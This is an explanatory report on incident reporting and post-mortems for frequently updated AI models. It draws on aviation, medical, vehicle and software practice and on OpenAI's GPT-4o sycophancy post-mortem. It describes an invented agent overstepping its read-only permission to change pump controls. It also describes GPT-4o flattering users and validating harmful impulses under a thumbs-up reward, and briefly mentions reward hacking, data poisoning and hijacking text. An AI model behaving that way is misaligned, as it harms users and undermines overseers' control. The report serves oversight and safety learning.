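# Incident reporting and post-mortems for AI systems that are updated often

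## What an AI incident is, and why frequent releases make it hard to learn from one

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit that someone had set for it. Incident reporting means telling an authority, or the people affected, about an incident. A post-mortem is an account, written afterwards, of what happened, why, and what will change. Other industries had both practices long before anyone applied them to AI. Developers of large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, face an added difficulty because they release new models every few weeks. An investigation can easily take longer than that, and by the time it ends many users may be on a different model from the one that failed.

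### The vocabulary, on an invented case

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to plan pump maintenance. Its written instructions let it read the pump controls but not change them. After a pressure alarm, it changes a setting anyway, and part of a town loses water. This is an incident, and it would be one even if no one had lost water, because the agent broke its limit. If an engineer's approval step had blocked the change, this would have been a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not.

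A version is one fixed set of model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds) together with its instructions and settings. One product name may refer to many versions over time. The water company's agent was running on the May version. Given the same alarm, the April version only messaged the engineer on duty, so the fault is a regression, meaning that the new version has it and the old one did not. The quickest remedy is a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version, in this case the April one.

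The root cause of an incident is the condition without which it would not have happened, as distinct from the event that triggered it. The alarm triggered this one, and there are at least two candidates for the root cause. The May version followed its written instructions less reliably than the April version did, and the agent's account had permission to change the pump controls, although nobody meant the agent to use that permission. The town would have kept its water if either condition had been absent, so a good post-mortem would name both. The difference between them matters when models change often, because a fix to the model needs checking again at each release, while a corrected permission stays correct whatever model comes next.

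Cybersecurity has a more settled vocabulary, but it only partly fits AI. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, and an adverse event as any event with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. An "incident" is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or one that violates law or security policy or imminently threatens to. Every example given involves an attacker, but there was none in the water company's case, where an agent used an account that the company had given it.

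At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two classes of AI incident. In the first, someone attacks the AI system, for example by stealing the model, poisoning its training data or planting text that hijacks its behaviour. In the second, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. This class runs from criminals who use a model to help build a weapon to models that state falsehoods, feed a user's delusions or engage in reward hacking (scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend). The classes can overlap, since planted text that makes an agent delete a customer's files is both an attack on AI and harm by AI. The working definition of the second class also requires harm, so an agent that breaks a limit and hurts nobody falls outside it. That seems a mistake if the aim is to learn, because those are the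 cheapest failures to learn from. (The laws that now require reports each draw the line somewhere else again.)

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often conflate three activities that happen around an incident. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) tries to distinguish them. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

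Incident response means containing the damage and restoring service in real time. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams do most of this work, sometimes with outside specialists. In the invented case, it is what the engineers do on the night of the incident and in the days after. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that an event has met a defined test, called the reporting threshold. The notice is one-way and due within a set time, usually because a law or agreement requires it. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It depends on trust and mostly happens before anything has gone wrong.

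Reporting a failed water supply to an authority does not restore it, and the authority may have no staff able to act on the report. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing a finding can trigger a duty to report it. It objects to deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis because it thinks they lead to premature and unreliable reports, and this objection looks sound. Nelson and colleagues write that when NIST issued the previous edition of their guidance, in 2012, organisations usually completed response and recovery within a day or two, so a review at the end was soon enough. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they advise organisations to share lessons as soon as they identify them. An early notice with the bare facts, followed by a later one with the cause, would meet both the Forum's concern about premature reports and Nelson and colleagues' concern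 about delay.

The Forum's case for narrow thresholds deserves more caution. It argues that broad definitions would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and it would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. It may be right about the volume, but its members are among the companies that would have to file the reports. The Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for the same NIST workshop. Its voluntary channel, which rests on a March 2025 agreement, has so far operated among member companies and covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Most of the Forum's examples are attacks or dangerous abilities. A blocked change to a pump might count as model autonomy, which is listed under "capabilities of concern", but this is unclear, and a water company would not hear about it through this channel.

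### The dates of an incident

An incident has a sequence of dates, some of which may stay blank. In the invented case, suppose the water company at first blames a faulty pump.

| Date | The invented case | Days after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent changes the pump setting | 0 |
| Discovery | The developer finds the forbidden change in its logs | 21 |
| Notice to those affected | The developer tells the water company | 24 |
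| Notice to an authority | The developer files a report | 28 |
| Public disclosure | The developer publishes a short statement | 49 |
| Finished post-mortem | The developer completes its account of the causes | 81 |
| Fix in use | A corrected version reaches the water company | 95 |

The detection lag is the time from the event until the developer discovers it, here 21 days. The notification lag is the time from discovery until the developer tells the affected party or the authority, here three and seven days respectively. The order of the steps can change. For instance, a rollback may protect users long before anyone has finished the post-mortem. Many incidents never become public.

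A reporting deadline needs a stated starting point. If a law counts from discovery, the first 21 days do not count, and this developer could meet a strict deadline even though its customer had spent those days repairing a pump that was not broken. Discovery is also hard to date. A log may record the forbidden change at once, an automatic alert may flag it a week later, and a person may read the alert a week after that. Even then, as Nelson and colleagues note, it often takes further analysis to tell whether adverse events amount to an incident.

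Long detection lags can occur even when a developer is careful. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in its policy for its most capable models that some misuse can be detected only across many requests, so its safeguards need to store usage data for a period. The *Claude Platform release notes* give a retention period of 30 days for Claude Fable 5.2. If a developer deletes its records after 30 days, a detection lag of 40 days delays the investigators and leaves them without the deleted evidence.

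### How fast models change

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of capability and tracks which model leads it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader up to June 2026. After GPT-4, the median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and acknowledges that a stricter count would lengthen several of the leads. But the count also leaves out the many releases that did not set a record.

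A single developer's release calendar is closer to what an investigator faces. Anthropic's *Release notes* list six launches over 111 days in 2026: Fable 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. The restricted Mythos models came out alongside the Fable models and are not counted separately. The average interval between launches was about 22 days, and it stayed about the same after Haiku 5.5 followed on 7 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

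A simple estimate follows. If a lag lasts $L$ days and a developer brings out a new model every $g$ days on average, then the number of releases during the lag is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{L}{g}$$

For a 60-day investigation, $N \approx 60/22 \approx 2.7$. For the 95 days between the event and the fix in the invented case, $N \approx 4.3$.

The eight launches were unevenly spaced, at intervals of 6 to 39 days. A 60-day investigation that opened on 1 July would have overlapped with one launch, and one that opened on 15 September would have overlapped with four. The average interval also depends on which releases one counts. Opus, Sonnet, Fable and Haiku are separate product lines, and a customer who uses Opus may not care about a new Haiku. Within the Opus line, Anthropic launched five successive versions in the 302 days between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026, or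 one every 60 days. On that count, a 60-day investigation ends at about the time the failed model's direct successor launches. The shorter average across all lines is the right one for a fault that comes from something they share, such as a training method, because each launch is then a chance to repeat it.

Counting launches also underestimates the number of versions, because a version includes instructions and settings as well as weights. On 7 October, for example, Anthropic restricted which web addresses agents on one of its services can open. An agent that misused the tool for opening web addresses in September might behave differently in an October rerun, even though the model and its name are the same.

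### Why a failure becomes hard to study

The developer may have withdrawn the failed version. In consumer apps, the default model can change within a day. Axios reported in *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) that Sonnet 5 became the default for all free and Pro users on its launch day, so a user trying to repeat a 29 June failure on 1 July would by default have reached a different model. A developer can also withdraw a model without warning. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launching it, following a US government request over security concerns, and restored it 19 days later.

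Models stay available much longer through the API, the interface by which other companies' software sends requests to a model, than in the app. Opus 4.1, for example, left the Claude app in January 2026 and the API in August. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and it lists its 2026 releases as staying available for at least a year after launch. A customer with API access can therefore usually rerun a failure throughout a 60-day investigation. Loss of access mainly affects app users and investigations of failures that are discovered late. Requests to a retired model fail, and Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retiring models.

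Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term, so it can in principle go back to an old model, but outsiders mostly cannot. It has kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paid subscribers and to API customers who ask, but has not promised the same for others. An outsider investigating an older failure therefore depends on the developer under investigation. The weights alone may not be enough, because rebuilding the version that failed also requires the instructions, settings and tools in use at the time, which someone must have kept.

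Engineers may also test the fix on a different model from the one that failed. If a developer finishes a post-mortem on Sonnet 5 in October, the correction would normally go into Sonnet 5.5 or a later model. If the new model passes the test, the fix may have worked, but it is also possible that the new model never had the fault or that the test no longer provokes it. The last is common because old tests often do not run on new models. Anthropic lists five ways in which code written for Sonnet 5 can break on Sonnet 5.5; for instance, a request that forces the model to use a tool now returns an error. Engineers must then rewrite the test, and they need the old model to show that the rewritten test still provokes the original failure.

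Finally, outputs vary between runs. A language model typically picks each fragment of text at random from the likely candidates, so the same request can fail once and produce a correct answer the next time. Customers could previously reduce this variation with a setting called temperature. Anthropic rejects any change to that setting on Claude 4.7 and later models, and removed it altogether from the API version of 21 October 2026.

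A rare failure can take many runs to reproduce. If a version fails with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure that occurs once in 100 runs, 100 reruns still leave a 37% chance of seeing nothing, and it takes 299 to bring that below 5%. For one that occurs once in 1,000 runs, it takes about 3,000, which is a lot if each run is an agent's task lasting several hours. These figures also assume that the investigator can recreate the original conditions, including the alarm, the state of the pumps and everything the agent had read that night. Checking a fix is difficult for the same reason. If the fix did nothing to a one-in-100 failure, 100 test runs would still show no failure more than a third of the time.

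## Practices borrowed from aviation, medicine, roads and software, up to 2024

One investigator may need thousands of runs to reproduce a rare failure, but an industry that pools its reports can see the same failure many times without reproducing it. Aviation, medicine, road transport and software engineering all had ways of pooling reports, or of learning from a single bad event, before AI developers needed them. Most proposals for AI borrow from at least one of these fields. The fields differ in who has to report, who investigates, and how well their records show which version of a product failed. The last difference matters a great deal for AI models.

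### Near misses and accidents in aviation

Pilots have good reason to keep quiet about a mistake that hurts nobody, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, can fine them or suspend their licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) encourages them to report such mistakes. The pilots' association AOPA traces the system to a 1974 airline crash, after which investigators found that parties in US aviation had not been sharing information. The FAA started the system in 1975 and within months handed the reports over to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

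The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles reports of unsafe conditions in aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics or anyone else who has seen something unsafe can fill in a form, which includes a strip identifying the reporter. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the names still attached. For every other report, they stamp the strip with the time, return it to the reporter as a receipt without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that could identify someone. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA after removing the names. They also publish periodic findings.

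The FAA does not ask NASA for names, and it does not use the reports to punish anyone except in cases involving a crime or an accident. If it learns of the same mistake from another source, such as radar data, it can record a violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years. The person must also use the stamped strip to prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the event, or of the date when they should have noticed it.

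This immunity is narrow, but it seems to have been enough to get people to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts the total since 1975 at more than two million reports. AI incident reports would be harder to anonymize. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so NASA can include the type in a report without identifying anyone. A report about an AI model is of little use without the version, which identifies the developer.

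When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. The operator must notify the board immediately and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until investigators take over. The airline, the manufacturer and other parties contribute technical staff, but the board alone determines the probable cause. It publishes its reasoning and recommendations but cannot force anyone to follow them. Wei and Heim see this lack of power as an advantage. They think companies cooperate more readily with an investigator that has no regulatory authority and is insulated from politics, and that companies take part to get access to the information.

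A final report on an air accident often takes a year or more. This delay is acceptable in aviation because an aircraft type stays in service for decades, and maintenance records show which parts and modifications an aircraft had on the day it crashed. If the design was at fault, the FAA can order a correction to every aircraft of the affected models, and the owners must log it. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would make about 17 launches during a year-long investigation.

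### Reports on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends mainly on reports from the companies it regulates. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in its central database, under mandatory rules. A device manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that its product may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The law therefore requires reports of some near misses, whereas ASRS relies on volunteers. The manufacturer normally has 30 days from learning of the event, or five working days if it needs to act quickly to protect the public. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

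The manufacturer also investigates, so the first account of the cause comes from the company whose product may be at fault. FDA staff can ask for more information, inspect the company or seek a recall. An AI developer investigating its own model has the same conflict of interest and the same advantage of knowing the product best.

Medical device reports record versions comparatively well. The form has fields for the model, serial and lot numbers, and for a unique identifier, which includes the version number for stand-alone software. If reporters fill in these fields, an analyst can check whether reports of a fault stop after an update.

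A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs a new FDA review, which would be unworkable for a product that changes every few weeks. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan of future changes in advance, including how the manufacturer will test each one. Changes that follow the plan need no further review. This suits a manufacturer that retrains its image-reading software on new scans. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because the developer does not know beforehand everything that the next version will do differently.

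### The US crash order for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered more than 100 named companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving. The order covers fully automated systems, such as those in robotaxis, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human remains responsible. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued that August, kept the same reporting criteria and lists over-the-air updates as a possible source of safety problems.

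The company had one calendar day to report a crash if the system had been on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds and someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". It had to send an update on the tenth day. It had to report all other crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly, and to file a monthly report even if it had no crashes to report. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports could cost up to $22,992 per violation per day, with a cap of about $115 million for a related series of violations.

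The reporting deadline ran from the moment the company received "notice", which NHTSA defined to include even unverified news articles and customer complaints. This is a good rule because it removes a common reason for delay, that the company is still working out whether there was an incident. But it does not shorten the time a company takes to learn of a crash. NHTSA acknowledges in its guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that makers of driver-assistance systems may never hear of some crashes, because private owners drive the cars and many cars send little data back. A company whose cars send back a lot of data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

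NHTSA has since relaxed the deadlines. An amendment gave companies five days to report less serious crashes from May 2023 (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, allows five days for the most serious ones as well. It also drops the fixed ten-day update and the empty monthly reports, and it exempts some minor crashes that cause no more than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA said it wanted to reduce unnecessary burdens while keeping the safety benefits. Few companies can find a cause within a day, so the longer deadline probably has little effect on what can be learned from a crash. It could do more harm by delaying the response, because a robotaxi fleet typically runs the same software in every car, and a fault that injures one person could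 injure another before the report is due.

The crash form has a field for the version of the automated system, but a company can ask NHTSA to keep the version and the written narrative confidential. If it does, the public file shows a redaction notice in place of the version. Under the 2025 rules, a company must update its report when it learns something materially new about any of nine listed fields, but the version is not one of them. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a certain kind of crash stopped after a software update.

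Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports either, because NHTSA does not require companies to say how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 separate crashes from the order's data, all with a fully automated system engaged. Readers cannot tell from that number alone whether the vehicles are safe. Even so, outsiders would know far less without the order. In 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) described it as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

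### What Cruise left out

Two years after the order took effect, a crash in San Francisco raised the question of whether companies that report promptly also report candidly. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). According to Fortune (2024), the taxi ran over her and stopped, but wrongly classified the crash as a side-impact collision. It then tried to pull over with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet, injuring her severely.

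The next day Cruise staff briefed officials from the city, the state and NHTSA. They played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but they did not mention the dragging aloud. Internet problems may have kept officials in all but one of the meetings from seeing the whole video. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said the video it saw ended before the dragging, but Cruise staff maintained that they had played the full version. Fortune reports that in early communications with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting her.

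Cruise also owed NHTSA written reports under the crash order. The one-day report and the ten-day update both left out the dragging. Smith (2024) notes that a "30-Day Report" did mention it, but the DMV had already suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, saying that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November 2023, and its chief executive resigned the same month. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a further $500,000. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business a month later.

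Cruise had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. According to Cruise's summary, the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors, went through more than 200,000 documents, and concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators in the 3 October briefings. This does not contradict the later admission, which concerned a written report. But the review was not independent in the way an NTSB investigation is. Smith points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's.

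The crash order made Cruise report quickly, but it let the company decide what to include in the narrative. The penalties came about a year later. A regulator that had received the complete video file and the car's logs on the first day could have found the dragging without being told. This problem is harder for AI regulators, because an agent's logs can run to thousands of pages and the important action may be a single line.

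### Blameless post-mortems

Software engineers tried to make candour easier by removing punishment, at least inside the company. In a blameless post-mortem, the writers assume that everyone involved acted reasonably given what they knew, and ask why the system allowed a reasonable action to do damage. Suppose an engineer at the water company in the invented case had given the AI agent permission to change the pump controls. The writers would leave out the engineer's name and ask why the software granted that permission by default and why nobody reviewed it.

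Engineers at the online marketplace Etsy popularised the term "blameless post-mortem" in 2012, and Google's engineers described their own practice in the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. At Google, a team writes a post-mortem after an outage that users notice and that exceeds a set size, after any loss of data, or after an engineer has to step in, for example to roll back a change. The team also writes one after a slow recovery or a failure that monitoring missed. The people who handled the incident write a timeline, explain the causes, and list corrections with a named owner for each. Colleagues review the draft and share it within the company. No outside body investigates, and the company decides whether to publish anything.

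Of these four fields, software keeps by far the best records of product updates. Engineers record every code change in a version-control system, with its author and time, so they can compare the version that failed with the one before it, line by line. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* estimates that about 70% of outages come from changes to a running system, so the first step after a failure is often to look at what changed recently and undo it.

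AI developers can roll back a model in the same way, but they cannot find a fault by reading the differences between two sets of weights, as an engineer can with changed lines of code. The weights may differ in billions of numbers. Reading the differences still works for the parts of a version written in words or code, such as its instructions and the permissions of its tools. For the weights, investigators have to examine the training data and methods, or test the two versions side by side.

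### Nine reporting systems compared

Wei and Heim systematically studied incident reporting in nine US industries to see what AI could take from older fields. The industries were nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From these cases and the literature, they derived seven dimensions along which reporting systems vary. ASRS and the crash order are opposites on almost all of them.

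| Dimension | ASRS | US crash order |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Accountability, by finding defects |
| Who submits and who receives | Individuals, to NASA | Named companies, to the regulator |
| Type of incident (safety, rights or security) | Safety | Safety |
| How far the risk has materialised | Mostly hazards and near misses | Crashes |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | NASA removes the names | NHTSA publishes the company's name |
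| Action after the report | Alerts and published findings | Public data, defect investigations, recalls |

Wei and Heim argue that a reporting system meant for learning and one meant to hold companies to account need opposite designs, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. Few systems try to do both, so Wei and Heim suggest running separate ones side by side, as aviation does.

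They see mandatory reporting as suited mainly to severe harm. For serious AI incidents, they suggest an early notice that the company can amend later. Their best evidence that such duties change behaviour is Kesari's 2023 study of data breaches, which found that when US states required companies to report breaches to the state's attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average. The wording of the reporting threshold also mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In the states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

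Mandatory reports alone would miss most of what there is to learn, because severe harm is rare. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate holds that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. They therefore recommend voluntary channels beside the mandatory ones, open to employees, users and third parties, and they stress that no one should face punishment for reporting their own near miss. (The later calls for safe harbours in AI, legal promises not to use a candid report against its author, rest on the same reasoning.)

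A voluntary channel for AI may not work as well as ASRS. NASA (2021) has presented ASRS as a model for other fields, but the US rail version, which NASA also runs, attracted only 23 of about 800 railroad companies. Wei and Heim expect similar trouble with AI developers, who compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. They add that unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, barely exist in AI. Collaboration between regulator and industry has served aviation well, but in AI it could let companies capture their regulator.

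Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-established reporting and did not weigh costs against benefits, so their study is better evidence of how to build a reporting system than of whether one makes an industry safer. None of the seven dimensions covers which version of the product failed. That omission may not matter much for dams, but an AI reporting system could make sensible choices on all seven and still collect reports that nobody can match to a model.

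### The AI Incident Database

Regulators in other fields could demand reports, but people studying AI failures had to start with what was already public. The AI Incident Database opened in November 2020. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) took aviation as the model, writing that the industry collects its failures in databases, whereas AI companies had no shared record and kept repeating the same mistakes. The database then held more than 1,000 reports, which are typically press articles, and several reports can describe one incident. By 2024, it had more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites and other sources, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

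Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it meets the criteria. After two years the editors had a backlog of reports that did not, called "issues", which described a danger but no harm or near harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed indexing these separately. It also introduced the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system as a known one. The definition left open whether a new version of a model is still "the same system".

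The AI Incident Database has less direct sources than its aviation counterparts. ASRS receives reports from people who were in the cockpit, and the NTSB has the flight recorder. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and its main counterpart, AIAAIC, draw mostly on news and trade media. A journalist can describe who was harmed and what the product did, but rarely has the logs, the instructions the model was running under or the exact version. Near misses inside a company hardly ever reach the press. Wei and Heim add that the databases often lack the information needed to learn about safety and have little support from industry, since most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

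Press coverage also follows public interest, so a rise in the number of entries might mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it or that more reporters are writing about it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tries to separate the first two explanations. The database is still useful as a list of things that can go wrong, and it does not depend on developers being willing to talk. But it is a poor basis for finding causes or checking whether an update fixed them.

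### A product that changed under a fixed name

By 2023 many users of ChatGPT suspected that it was changing without notice, and some thought it was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested this by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of the two models behind it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on seven kinds of task: mathematics problems, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, questions that require several pieces of knowledge, writing code, US medical licensing exams and visual reasoning. The comparison was possible because OpenAI still offered both dated versions of each model through its API, although the ChatGPT app showed users only the product name.

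In the best-known result, GPT-4 correctly identified whether a number was prime or composite 84% of the time in March and 51% in June. Guessing would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of each. GPT-3.5 did much better in June than in March. Chen and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when a prompt asked it to. They also found that it followed users' instructions less well in general, and they suggest this as a common factor behind many of the changes.

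Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. In their own tests, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", and neither seemed to check whether the number was prime. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and the figures of 84% and 51% come from the revised test. The coding test had a similar weakness, because an answer passed only if the code ran exactly as delivered. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, but the code itself was not necessarily any worse.

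The objection is a good one if the question is whether GPT-4 had become less capable. It matters less for incidents, because harm comes from what a system does rather than what it is capable of. If a company's software had run GPT-4's code exactly as received, it could have worked in March and failed in June without the company changing anything. For that company, this would have been a regression even if the June model was better at programming.

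Comparing two versions three months apart cannot show when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) therefore put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT repeatedly, some monthly and some daily, and treated the model as a black box that might change at any time. Anyone who depends on a model can also ask it a fixed set of questions regularly, and will often notice a change within days. But such a test cannot show whether the developer changed the weights, the instructions or a setting, or why, so outsiders need the developer to explain what happened.

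## Developers publish post-mortems of faulty model updates, 2025 to early 2026

In 2025 AI developers began to publish post-mortems of faulty model updates, apparently without any law requiring it. The post-mortems covered a chatbot that flattered its users, another that praised Hitler, and coding assistants that got worse for reasons their developers couldn't at first identify. Some of these faults did so little harm that "incident" is a strong word for them. But they got past the same checks that are supposed to stop dangerous faults, and the developers described those checks in unusual detail.

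Most of the faults arose in training, instructions or serving. Training faults change the model's weights. Instruction faults come from the system prompt, the text that the developer puts in front of every conversation. Serving faults come from the computers and software that run the finished model.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users quickly complained that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with them to please them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) shared an example in which ChatGPT called a joke business plan "genius" and, according to the user, advised investing $30,000 in it. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious behaviour, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and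 urging impulsive actions.

By Sunday, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April. It blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised better training techniques, more "guardrails" for honesty, more testing by users and a choice of personalities. It did not mention that staff had tested the update and had doubts about it. Another developer could learn from the post only that user feedback can mislead. Willison called it "relatively thin". Three days later OpenAI published a much longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explained which signal was new, which tests OpenAI had and lacked, and why it had launched the update anyway. Willison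 compared this account to a good post-mortem of an outage.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers start with a model that has already learned to predict text and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Engineers often test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them into one version.

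The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measures.

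A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and each new signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 points above the candid one. If the new signals together have weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer leads by

$$0.3(1-w) - 0.5w = 0.3 - 0.8w$$

With one new signal of weight 0.2, the candid answer still leads by 0.14. With two such signals it trails by 0.02, and training now favours flattery. An engineer who had tested each signal separately would have seen no problem. (OpenAI has not published how it actually combines its signals.)

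### Why the tests passed

Before a launch, OpenAI ran the candidate model through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Finally, it gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the product.

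The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those in the launch process specifically tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged it, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of launch testing. The A/B test had a deeper flaw because it counted thumbs-up ratings, and a reward for those ratings was one of the suspected causes of the sycophancy. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore do well on the test.

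The human testers did better. OpenAI wrote that some of them had felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the candidate's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI did not count the channel as part of hands-on testing. But a reader of the post-mortem would conclude that the testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, when it seems that they had.

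OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update because of its testers' impressions, even though the other results were good. It launched the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call". Four employees told the Times that users were also more likely to come back daily to this version. The post-mortem lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, but does not report the usage results for this update.

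OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and it promised further changes:

- Behavioural problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Volunteers will try some updates before launch, in an "alpha" phase.
- Spot checks and interactive testing will count for more in the final decision.
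- Offline evaluations and A/B tests will improve.
- New evaluations will check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

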